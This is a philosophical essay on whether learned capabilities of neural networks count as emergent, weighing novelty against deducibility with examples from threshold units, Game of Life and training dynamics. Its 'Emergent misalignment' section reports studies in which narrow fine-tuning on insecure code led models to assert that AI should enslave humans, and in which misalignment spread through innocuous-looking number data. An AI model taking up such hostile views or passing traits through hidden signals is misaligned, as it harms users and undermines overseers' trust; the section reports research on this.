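Butterfield argues that emergence and deducibility are logically independent, meaning that a case can have both, either one alone, or neither. As an example with neither, Butterfield uses pairs of theories on unrelated topics. This is correct but uninformative, since nobody would expect to deduce economics from astronomy. A trained network is a better example, because the undeduced fact does arise from the base.

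A property that nobody knows how to deduce need not be novel. Suppose one weight of a trained language model, printed to eight decimal places, ends in 7. If the base contains the network's architecture, training objective, data and random seed, and any means except running the training is permitted, nobody knows how to deduce the 7. But ending in 7 is not novel relative to the other weights, since roughly one in ten of them also ends in 7. The weight's full value may be unique, but every weight has some value, and an unusual value is hardly a new kind of property.

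The table combines this case with the small network. The comparison class is single threshold units in every cell but the last, where it is the model's other weights.

| | Deducible from the base | Not deducible from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Computing exclusive-or, given all the weights, thresholds and wiring | Computing exclusive-or, given only h₁ and h₂ |
| Not novel | Giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same answer, given all the weights, thresholds and wiring | The last decimal of a trained weight, given everything about the training except a run of it |

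The entry in the upper right cell is correct because h₁ and h₂ alone do not determine what the network computes. If the output unit fired whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeded 0.5, the same two units would compute ordinary "or", which is 1 when both inputs are 1.

The weight is the least secure entry, because "no known shortcut" is weaker than a proof that none exists. The table also changes the base from cell to cell, and a sceptic might suspect that this produces the independence. It doesn't. Keep single threshold units as the class throughout, and let the base contain h₁, h₂ and the fact that a third threshold unit, with unknown weights and threshold, reads them. Four properties of the exclusive-or network then give all four combinations:

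- It computes exclusive-or. This is novel, and the base does not settle it.
- It stays silent when both inputs are 0. Single units can do this too, and the base does not settle it, because the third unit might fire all the time.
- It gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same answer. This follows from the base, because h₁ and h₂ respond only to the sum of the inputs, but h₁ alone does the same.
- Somebody could make it compute exclusive-or by adjusting one unit. This follows from the base, and it is true of no single threshold unit.

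McKenzie writes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or irreducibility is necessary or sufficient for novelty. With the definitions used here, the examples show that non-deducibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty. They also count against part of Erica Onnis's doctoral thesis *Emergence*. Onnis reasonably prefers novelty as a criterion because irreducibility describes only what emergence is not. But Onnis also claims that phenomena are irreducible because they are novel, and the exclusive-or network is novel without being irreducible. The explanation could still hold for some more demanding kind of novelty, and Onnis distinguishes several.

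A broader definition of novelty can hide its independence from non-deducibility. According to David Yates's *Emergence*, a review of Humphreys's 2016 book of the same title, Humphreys calls something novel with respect to a domain if it lies outside the domain's closure, meaning everything the domain yields under some chosen criterion. Yates points out that if the criterion is deducibility, whatever nobody can deduce from the domain counts as novel. The last decimal of a weight would then count as novel just because nobody could deduce it.

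### Is novelty too cheap?

Every whole has some property that its parts lack. Rueger (2000), in *Physical Emergence, Diachronic and Synchronic*, gives the example of three pieces of metal that weigh 3 kg each and 9 kg together. If having such a property is enough for emergence, then every whole is emergent and the term can't be used to distinguish some wholes from others.

Rueger replies that the pieces of scrap metal already had weight, and the pile only has a different amount of it. A new value of an old property is traditionally called "resultant" and is not novel. The same reasoning rules out many claims of emergence based on test scores. A model that gets 65% on a test where its predecessor got 60% does not necessarily have a new capability.

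William Wimsatt, a philosopher whose account Rueger discusses, proposes a test based on how a system's parts are organised. A property is aggregative if it meets four conditions: it survives rearranging the parts or swapping them for similar ones; adding or removing parts may change its amount but not its kind; it survives taking the whole apart and reassembling it; and the parts neither help nor hinder one another. A property that fails any of these conditions is emergent. Weight meets all four, but the exclusive-or network's ability to compute its function fails at least three. If h₁ and h₂ exchange places, the output unit compares h₂ − h₁ with 0.5 and never fires. If h₂ is removed, the network computes ordinary "or". The fourth condition fails because h₂ contributes only by suppressing the output.

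But a clock also fails Wimsatt's test and so counts as emergent, although Broad treated clocks as a standard example of something that is not. The test separates organised wholes from heaps, and organised wholes are very common. McKenzie readily accepts this and calls emergent phenomena ubiquitous. Anyone who wants emergence to be rare needs a further condition.

Rueger's own condition is a qualitative change of behaviour under a small change in a control parameter, which is a quantity that somebody could adjust from outside, such as friction. The main example is the van der Pol oscillator:

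x″ − η(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0

Here x is the displacement, x′ its rate of change and x″ its acceleration, and η is the control parameter. When η is 0, the equation describes an ideal oscillator without friction. It swings for ever at whatever size it started with. When η is greater than 0, the middle term feeds energy in while x lies between −1 and 1 and takes energy out beyond those limits. For small η, the size A of the swing then changes at a rate of approximately

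ηA(4 − A²)/8

This is positive if A is below 2 and negative if A is above 2. So unless the oscillator starts completely at rest, it ends up swinging with an amplitude of about 2. Mathematicians call this pattern a limit cycle. An early use of the equation was to model the heartbeat, which also returns to its rhythm after a disturbance.

Any increase of η from 0, however small, creates the limit cycle, whereas a small increase from 0.5 only slightly changes its period. Rueger makes this difference exact with diagrams that plot position against velocity. When η = 0, the diagram consists of closed loops around the centre. When η > 0, the paths spiral towards a single loop, and no smooth deformation turns one diagram into the other. Novelty is still relational on this account, because the limit cycle is new relative to a reference system, the oscillator with η = 0.

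Rueger also calls the limit cycle irreducible and treats novelty and irreducibility as two descriptions of the same thing. This doesn't threaten the independence of novelty and non-deducibility, because Rueger means irreducibility to the reference system. The motion with small η stays close to the motion with η = 0 for a short time but drifts away from it over a long time, so adding small corrections to the η = 0 motion in the usual way does not produce it. The limit cycle still follows from the equation with η > 0, as the formula for A shows. Butterfield separately objects that such a breakdown at a limit is not sufficient for emergence. In some sequences of geometrical figures, the dimension jumps at the limit although nothing emergent appears.

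Rueger's condition is hard to apply to comparisons of language models by size. It requires a small change in a parameter and a diagram of behaviour on each side of the change. The increase from 13 billion weights to GPT-3's full 175 billion is large, and a pair of test scores does not provide such a diagram. The condition might suit a comparison between neighbouring checkpoints better, if researchers could specify what counts as the same kind of behaviour.

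### From new properties to new kinds of thing

In *1. Transformational Emergence*, Humphreys criticises philosophers for concentrating on how a whole depends on its parts at one moment, and proposes studying how things change over time. In transformational emergence, an element of a domain becomes a different kind of element, with at least one new property and different laws. For example, rational people may become violent when they join a mob. The mob's behaviour may then follow from its members' current psychology, even if it does not follow from their psychology before they joined.

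Humphreys offers the mob only as an illustration, because neuroscience might one day explain both kinds of behaviour together. In *2. The Origin of the Universe Argument*, Humphreys gives a more serious example from particle physics. A muon exists for about two microseconds and then usually turns into an electron and two neutrinos. According to the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, the muon has no parts, so it cannot simply have split into them. The new particles have properties that the muon lacked. *A New Look at Emergence. Or When After is Different* (Guay and Sartenaer, 2016) defends a related account and supports it with the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs among electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field.

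Humphreys counts it as an advantage that physics explains how the muon changes, so nobody has to accept the emergence as a brute fact. Yates doubts this, because if a deeper theory explained the transformation, Humphreys would no longer count it as ontological emergence, as with the mob. Real cases must therefore lack a deeper explanation. Yates seems to be right. The Standard Model brings the decay under a law, but Broad's silver chloride would also have obeyed a law, which Broad still had to accept as basic.

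Training a network is more like the mob example than the muon example. Training changes a neuron's weights, which changes its response to a given input, but the neuron still computes a weighted sum and passes it through f. The gradient descent rule accounts for each change. So the trained neuron may respond in ways that are new relative to the untrained one without becoming a different kind of thing in Humphreys's sense.

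### New powers and the collapse objection

A new property can bring a new power in a modest sense. The 9 kg of metal will tip a balance that no 3 kg piece would, and a device built on the exclusive-or network can switch on a lamp when exactly one switch is up. The laws governing the parts account for both effects. Defenders of strong emergence usually assert a fundamentally new power, one that those laws would not account for. Proof that a capability is novel relative to single neurons, or to smaller models, is therefore no evidence of such a power.

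A new power may still be deducible. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, notes that a whole might have a power that its base lacks but that someone could deduce from full knowledge of the base. Broad would call such a power reducible, whereas Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson would call it strongly emergent because they define strong emergence by new powers.

Critics reply that no power of a whole is new. Taylor's *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* (2022) develops this into the collapse objection, which extends Grelling's hydrogen argument to every account of strong emergence. Sodium already has the disposition to form, with chlorine, a compound that dissolves in water, so the solubility of salt was already in the base. An emergentist can exclude such dispositions from the base, but needs an independent reason to do so. Excluding all dispositions would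 work for salt, but Taylor argues that other cases collapse through properties that are not dispositions, so each repair protects only some of the cases emergentists favour.

Baysan and Wilson have several replies. One is that the base has the new power only indirectly, because it is a precondition for the feature that has the power directly. They compare this to a chain of causes, in which an early link produces the final effect less directly than a late one. Taylor answers that the links of a chain differ in how close they are in time to the effect, whereas a whole and its base exist together, and no other obvious difference could replace closeness in time. A second reply counts a power as new if the interactions on a given list of fundamental physical interactions are not enough to ground it. This is more promising, though it gives up the idea of a power that is new without qualification.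 The list has the same role as the comparison class in ordinary novelty, and the power may no longer count as emergent if interactions are added to the list.

Others accept the collapse but try to show that it does not threaten emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sydney Shoemaker's view that the parts have "latent" powers, which take effect only in certain arrangements. On this view, emergence is about when powers take effect, and an observer who had seen the parts only in other arrangements would have no sign of them. Some researchers similarly think that post-training only brings out abilities a base model already has.

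Fritzman answers the objection differently. Knowing everything that sodium could produce would require considering every relation in which it could stand to other things, and Fritzman argues that this would take more information than the universe can hold. Fritzman concludes that the deduction is physically impossible and that strong emergence is everywhere. But the limit applies to whoever does the deducing. Broad set such limits aside when he imagined an archangel, and sodium could have a power even if no computer could list it. Fritzman considers and rejects this objection, but the resulting notion of strong emergence is still so broad that it hardly distinguishes minds from salt.

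Taylor's solution is to define emergence by explanation instead of new powers, which brings the account closer to non-deducibility than to novelty. A property is emergent if no explanation is available of why, as a matter of natural necessity, components in a certain arrangement always have it. Citing sodium's disposition doesn't remove emergence in this sense, because "sodium forms a soluble compound with chlorine" only restates what needs explaining. The exclusive-or network is not emergent by this standard, because the arithmetic explains it completely.

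The collapse objection has much less force against novelty relative to a comparison class. The unit h₁ has the disposition to compute exclusive-or when joined in the right way to h₂ and an output unit, but it still doesn't compute exclusive-or. It fires on the input (1, 1), where exclusive-or requires 0.

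## What follows from a training objective and what does not

A common argument for calling learned capabilities emergent relies on non-deducibility, with the training objective as the deduction base:

1. The capability is not deducible from the training objective.
2. Whatever is not deducible from the training objective is emergent.
3. So the capability is emergent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Kelly comes close to asserting premise 1 in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, writing that the internal organisation of a language model is "not derivable from the objective function alone". Kelly compares describing such a model by its objective to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved the landscape it did.

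Millière and Buckner warn against an inference in the opposite direction, which they call the redescription fallacy. An example is the argument that because pre-training minimises the error in predicting tokens, a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. This treats the objective as a complete description of the trained system. The argument for emergence avoids that mistake, but it still depends on how much the objective determines about the trained system, and much of that question can be answered mathematically.

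### The loss and the ideal predictor

Let p(x | c) be the probability that token x follows context c in the data, and let q(x | c) be the probability that the model gives it. The loss is the model's average error:

L(q) = −E[log q(x | c)]

Here E is the average over contexts and next tokens drawn from the data. Adding and subtracting log p(x | c) inside the average splits the loss in two:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

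H(p) is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p − log q, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p in every context that occurs in the data.

Suppose that after some context the next word is "tea" three times in four and "coffee" otherwise. The entropy is about 0.562. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average error of 0.693, so its divergence is 0.131. Training can remove this divergence, but no model can have an average error below 0.562.

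The objective and the data distribution p determine the ideal predictor, whose distribution q equals p. If every sum in the data is followed by the correct total, the ideal predictor adds correctly on the kinds of sums the data contain. If 2% of the totals are wrong, it assigns 2% of its probability to wrong totals.

The training objective alone determines almost nothing about what the best model predicts, because every possible predictor is ideal for some data, namely the text it would generate itself. A model that answers every sum with "7" has the lowest possible loss on a corpus in which every sum has the answer "7". The objective implies only that the best model reproduces the probabilities in the data, whatever the data are. This still requires more than a correct top guess. An objective that counted only whether the top guess was right would give the same score to a model that assigned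 "tea" a probability of 0.75 and one that assigned it 0.99.

### Three thousand sums

Developers only ever have a finite sample from the distribution, which leaves much more undetermined than the full distribution would. For example, a network might train to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 on 3,000 of the 10,000 ordered pairs.

A lookup table that stores the 3,000 training answers and returns 0 for every other pair makes no errors on the training sums. Neither does a true adder, which works out each total, so the objective gives them the same score. The network has not seen the other 7,000 sums, and each could be assigned any of 199 totals, from 0 to 198, so there are 199^7000 ways to fill in the remaining answers. Only one of these is addition, and the training sums are consistent with all of them.

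A person would guess addition because it is the simplest rule that fits, but −log q does not score simpler rules better. Developers sometimes add a penalty on large weights, and the resulting objective does score some completions better than others. Whether addition scores best depends on how the network turns weights into answers.

Networks sometimes find the general rule. *Automation Without Understanding* describes a small network trained on modular arithmetic, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network could have fitted its training examples by memorising them, but researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had learned a general method. The objective and the examples alone cannot fully explain why it learned that method instead of memorising.

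### A ladder of deduction bases

Two very simple networks, each trained to add two numbers a and b, show what that something might be. One is a single linear unit that computes w₁a + w₂b + k, where w₁, w₂ and k are adjustable. The other is a table with 10,000 separate adjustable entries, one for each pair of numbers. Both start from random values, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between each network's answer and the correct sum.

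For the linear unit, any three training pairs that do not lie on one line force w₁ and w₂ to be 1 and k to be 0. The unit then adds every other pair correctly too. In the table, a training sum changes only its own entry, so the 7,000 entries without a training sum keep their initial random values. The two networks therefore answer untrained pairs differently, even though they have the same objective and training data.

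| Deduction base | What follows about the sums |
|---|---|
| Objective | The best model matches the data, whatever the data are |
| Objective and training data | The best model gets the 3,000 training sums right |
| Objective, data, architecture and optimiser | The linear unit gets all 10,000 right; the table's answers to the other 7,000 remain open |
| All of these, with the random seed and data order | Every answer of either network |
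| Trained weights and architecture | Every answer, from one run of the network per sum |

A large language model falls between the linear unit and the table in how tightly it constrains the completion, and nobody has a general theory of which completion gradient descent will find. The architecture alone settles some questions. Millière and Buckner point out that complexity theory gives provable limits on what transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can compute under various constraints, and these limits hold for any training data. An architecture can also settle part of a question. A network that ignores the order of its two inputs must give the same answer for 57 + 68 and 68 + 57. If the training pairs are a random selection, this reduces the number of independent open answers from 7,000 to about 2,500.

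The full training setup, including the objective, the random seed, the data order and the hardware's rounding rules, determines the trained weights. A capability is therefore deducible from that setup if running the whole training counts as a derivation. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can also work out every answer the model would give without knowing the objective. A capability that is not deducible from the objective alone can therefore still be deducible from the weights and architecture.

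### French and the charge of triviality

Premise 1 is true of nearly every capability, but only because so little follows from the objective alone. This makes premise 2 suspect. Suppose a language model can write French. If the developers had used the same objective on a corpus containing only Chinese, the model would not be able to write French, so this ability does not follow from the objective and is emergent by premise 2. The same is true of the model's tendency to continue "New" with "York", and of its ability to recite a telephone number that it memorised because a thousand web pages repeated it. Yet nobody who had looked at the corpus would find any of this surprising.

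Grelling's hydrogen example showed that a base can be too rich for anything to be emergent. So little can be deduced from the training objective without the data that a memorised telephone number would count as emergent, just as a new mathematical proof would.

One reply is to accept the result, as CSET does when it calls every ability of a neural network emergent. CSET says that nobody designed these abilities, whereas engineers can explain a car part by part because they designed each part. It also concedes that a term applying to so many systems is often of limited use, and quotes Bedau's description of emergence as "the rule rather than the exception".

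This position is consistent, but it conflates an ability that nobody designed with one that is hard to predict from the parts. When an analyst fits a straight line to house prices, nobody designs the slope, but anybody with the data can calculate it. The linear unit's ability to add is similar. Conversely, a person wrote the rule of the Game of Life, and its patterns still surprise people. CSET's footnote explains emergence as great difficulty in predicting the whole from the parts, and the absence of a designer doesn't establish that difficulty.

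Millière and Buckner similarly move from the claim that some capacities are by-products of text prediction to the claim that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training. But people often foresee by-products. For example, the makers of the first light bulbs wanted light but knew the bulbs would also produce heat.

The other reply is to enlarge the base to include the data, the architecture and the optimiser. This makes premise 2 much more plausible, since a capability that nobody could deduce from all of that would be remarkable. But premise 1 is then no longer obvious. A defender would have to show that the deduction is impossible, and researchers have already made some deductions of this kind, at least in outline.

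### Deducing behaviour from the training problem

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to infer language models' strengths and weaknesses from the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting each word from the words before it (autoregression). Biologists reason about animals in the same way. Clark's nutcracker lives on thousands of seeds it has buried, so it should have a good memory for places. It does better in memory experiments than the scrub jay, which depends less on buried food.

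McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from the task of next-word prediction, the distribution of text on the internet, and the fact that neural networks are statistical systems. All three apply even to tasks with a single right answer. Models should be more accurate on common tasks than on rare tasks of equal complexity, and more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They should also sometimes be more accurate when the input is probable, but this effect should be weaker.

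The reasoning behind the prediction about answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so only one message fits a given ciphertext. P(input | output), the probability of the ciphertext given the message, is therefore zero for every other message, and how common a message is should make no difference. But a network rarely estimates a probability as exactly zero. If it gives the ciphertext a probability of 0.9 given the right message and 0.01 given a wrong one, and the wrong message is a thousand times more common in English, the network will rate the wrong message about 11 times more probable than the right one.

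McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, using sentences of high, medium and low probability. GPT-4's accuracy varied as they had predicted:

| Task | Comparison | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probable or improbable answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
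| Encoding in rot-13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% | 11% |

The errors often seem to come from a bias towards ordinary English. When the cipher used a rare shift of 12 places, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

These are real predictions, but they give only the direction of a difference, not its size. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models are incapable of them. Kelly writes that failures like these follow directly from the training objective, but an ideal predictor would decode rot-13 without error if the ciphers in its data were correct. Predicting the failures therefore also requires the premise that a real network only approximates the ideal predictor, and does so statistically.

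Later models provided a test of how complete the base had been. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with OpenAI's o1, which had learned by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, scoring 99.9%, for example, at forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% from the first. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. When every word in a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. McCoy and colleagues concluded that such an analysis has to include every kind of optimisation that developers apply to a model.

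Some of the tasks have since become too easy to show the effect. *Embers of Autoregression* used counting as one of its tasks. When *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six newer models a letter-counting task, they were right 80.3% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of it. Two of the six made no mistakes either way, so their results can't test a prediction about which questions produce more errors.

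### Deducing structure inside the network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted what would form inside a network trained on data from hidden Markov models. These are simple random processes with a few hidden states. At each step the process moves from one state to another and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. These probabilities are called the belief state.

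One of their processes emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 (weight 1/3) or a random digit that came up 1 (weight 1/6), so the odds are 2 to 1 that a random digit comes next. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random digit, and the observer knows that a 0 will follow.

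The example also shows why predicting one token at a time can require information about later ones. After the tokens 0 and 1, the next token is the random digit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, as they were before the observer had seen anything. But the token after that is now certain to be 0. An observer that kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell these two situations apart and would make an avoidable error one step later.

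When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the process and then trained a small transformer only to predict the next token. They recorded the final layer's 64 numbers, or activations, for each input and used linear regression to look for the triangle in them. They found the fractal, which developed gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

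A second process emits two random digits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A network that stored only those probabilities would not need to keep such states apart. The trained network did keep them apart, although Shai and colleagues could find the full pattern only by combining the activations of all the layers. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances inside the network, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%.

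Kelly argues that knowing the objective is not enough to predict which internal structures will appear. That is correct for the objective alone, but here the objective and the data-generating process together suggested a very specific structure. The deduction still had gaps, because the theorem behind it applies to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so for transformers the prediction was only a well-motivated hypothesis.

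The linear arrangement does not follow from the theory either. Shai and colleagues report that someone set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the exclusive-or task perfectly without arranging the belief states linearly. The trained network is also a transformer that does well on this task, so the objective, the data and the general architecture do not determine the arrangement. Gradient descent presumably helps determine it.

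The experiments used processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and they left open whether the network uses the pattern to make its predictions. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models, without further training, sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The divergence D(p ‖ q) of the language models' predictions from the true probabilities fell over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Linear regression could then recover the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit).

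When Balcells and colleagues replaced the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief state, the predictions became much worse, but replacing it with the correct one did little harm. This is good evidence that the models use the pattern. However, the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict almost optimally, so the result applies to models that succeed. The exception was the smallest model, which on some processes did no better than a predictor that uses only the previous token. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) found that language models also track a hidden variable in text that looks natural.

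### Emergent misalignment

Other effects of training surprised researchers. In 2025 Betley et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o to write insecure code, and reported the results in *Emergent Misalignment*. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account. The training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that had a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

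This is a tendency, not a capability, because the model does not produce such answers reliably and nobody set it that task. The question of deducibility is the same, however. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Betley and colleagues add in their supplementary notes that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour. They defend the word "emergent" partly for that reason and partly because the effect is stronger in larger models, but they acknowledge that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell consider this use too broad.

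The experts' surprise makes the effect epistemically emergent for them, but it doesn't show that nobody could have deduced it from a fuller base. The fine-tuning objective and the 6,000 examples were certainly not enough to deduce it. The examples never ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, so its answer to that question has no effect on the loss, as with the 7,000 unseen sums. An expert who expected only the model's programming to change was also going beyond the objective and the data, by assuming that everything else would stay the same. The model's answers to such questions depend on its weights before fine-tuning and on how gradient descent changes them.

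In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. The model did not become broadly misaligned. Both training sets contained identical answers, so the answers alone do not determine whether a model becomes broadly misaligned.

A reader may not be able to see the relevant features of the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 obviously sinister numbers, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A deduction base that includes "the data" must therefore include the exact tokens, because a description of their apparent content can omit the features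 that affect the model.

Later experiments confirmed the basic finding but complicated it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect with bad advice instead of bad code, and found slightly more misalignment when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it tested. By contrast, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle. In its experiments, a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Anyone asking whether the effect was deducible therefore has to say which effect they mean, because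 it is much easier to predict that a model will give some harmful answers than to predict a particular pattern of them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that part of the pattern is predictable before fine-tuning begins. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning examples and 822 test questions, and measured how far the activations for each question were from the average for the examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. The original models showed almost no such correlation. Reformatting the training examples without changing their content reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

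Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used activations from before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers to different questions would be. Both results depend on adding the original model's activations to the base. They predict which questions will get bad answers, given that the training examples are of a kind already known to cause misalignment. Neither is a prediction, made without knowing about the effect, that narrow training would have broad consequences.

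Such a forecast would need a reason to expect gradient descent to produce general misalignment when a narrow change would fit the examples equally well. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and others suggesting that the general solution is more stable and easier for training to reach. Their own experiments are consistent with this. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no version of the model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly less misaligned. This may be the premise the experts lacked in 2025, but researchers found it by training the models and measuring the results.

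## Capabilities that can be derived only by running the training

A capability can be deduced from the full training set-up if running the training counts as a derivation. Mark Bedau's account of emergence treats derivations of that kind as a special case. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system S made of small parts. The states of the parts are its microstates, and a rule called the microdynamic, D, governs how they change from one step to the next. A macrostate P is a property of the whole that consists in some arrangement of the microstates. Then:

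P is weakly emergent if and only if P can be derived from D and the external conditions of S, but only by simulation

External conditions are whatever affects the parts from outside the system. In a closed system with a deterministic rule, the only external condition is the starting state. Any new material that enters later also counts. Simulating the system means starting from these conditions and applying D repeatedly, so the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look.

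The later states of some systems can be calculated without working through the earlier ones. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives the example of an ideal pendulum, whose position at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω depends on its frequency. The formula works as easily for the millionth swing as for the first. Nobody has such a formula for the position of the ball in a pinball machine.

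Weakly emergent properties are therefore deducible, and even predictable in principle, which separates them from the properties that Broad had in mind.

### The R pentomino

Bedau's main examples come from the Game of Life. The glider repeats itself, so anyone can work out its whole future on an empty grid. The R pentomino, like the glider, has five live squares. Three form a column, one sits to the right of the top square, and one sits to the left of the middle square. The pattern soon breaks up into a spreading mess that throws off gliders. The number of live squares would grow for ever if the pattern kept producing gliders that flew away undisturbed.

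As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to apply the rule and watch. After 1,103 steps the pattern settles into a stable state, so its growth is bounded, and Bedau counts this bounded growth as weakly emergent. The derivation also requires someone to recognise that only familiar patterns are left and that their futures are easy to work out, but nobody could have known without the run that this reasoning would apply.

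Bedau insists that "can" and "only" in the definition are metaphysical, not epistemological. P meets the definition if a derivation of P exists and every such derivation is a simulation, whether or not anyone has discovered this. Even a "Laplacian supercalculator" would have to simulate, though it would do so much faster than people do.

Jessica Wilson objects that a macrostate derivable only by simulation could still be nothing over and above its microstates, in which case the need to simulate would be only a limit on knowledge. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, replies that a limit on every possible knower usually has its source in the world. For example, Georg Cantor proved that the natural numbers cannot be paired off with the real numbers, so even a cleverer mathematician could not do it.

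The comparison is fair where there is a proof, but Bedau says he knows of none for the R pentomino and relies on empirical support. A related theorem is that no single procedure can decide, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever stabilise, because the Game can carry out any computation that a computer can. The theorem doesn't rule out a short cut for a particular pattern, and it has little bearing on a training run of fixed length, since running it to the end always settles the question. Bedau's definition may well be metaphysical, but the usual evidence that something satisfies it is that people have looked for a short cut and not found one.

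### Training as a simulation

The definition carries over to neural networks fairly directly:

| | Game of Life | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate | Which squares are alive | The values of all the weights |
| Microdynamic | The rule for live and dead squares | The gradient descent update |
| External conditions | The starting pattern | The initial weights, and the data in the order of their arrival |
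| Macrostate | Bounded growth | A capability, such as adding three-digit numbers |

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training in this form. If θ₀ is the list of initial weights and F is one training step, then

θ₁ = F(θ₀; ξ₁), θ₂ = F(θ₁; ξ₂), and so on up to θ_T

Here ξ stands for the chance factors at each step, such as the selection of training examples and small irregularities in the hardware.

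Training differs from the Game of Life in several ways. In the Game of Life a square responds only to its neighbours, whereas each weight's update depends on many other weights throughout the network. This does not exclude training from Bedau's account, because he says only that microdynamics are "usually" local. Training is also an open system, because data enter at every step. And the final weights do not display a capability in the way that a grid displays a glider. Somebody has to run the finished model on test questions, which is a separate and usually much smaller computation.

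Some learned capabilities are not weakly emergent by this definition. For example, three suitable training sums are enough to solve for the weights of the single linear unit that learned to add two numbers, without any gradient descent. The unit resembles the pendulum in this respect. Nobody knows of any equations that would replace training in this way for a language model that adds.

### One bit in one weight

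Bedau names sensitivity to initial conditions, the "butterfly effect", as one source of weak emergence. Neural networks are highly sensitive in this way. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories. They then repeated the training with one initial weight changed by the smallest amount the computer could represent, on the order of 10⁻¹⁰, and everything else the same. After three passes through the training pictures, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points.

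At the end of training, the two networks' accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, a difference of 12 pictures in a test set of 10,000. But when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many such one-bit changes, pairs of networks gave different answers on an average of 10.6% of the test pictures, almost as many as pairs that began with completely different weights (10.7%). In networks with no hidden layer, a one-bit change altered none of the answers.

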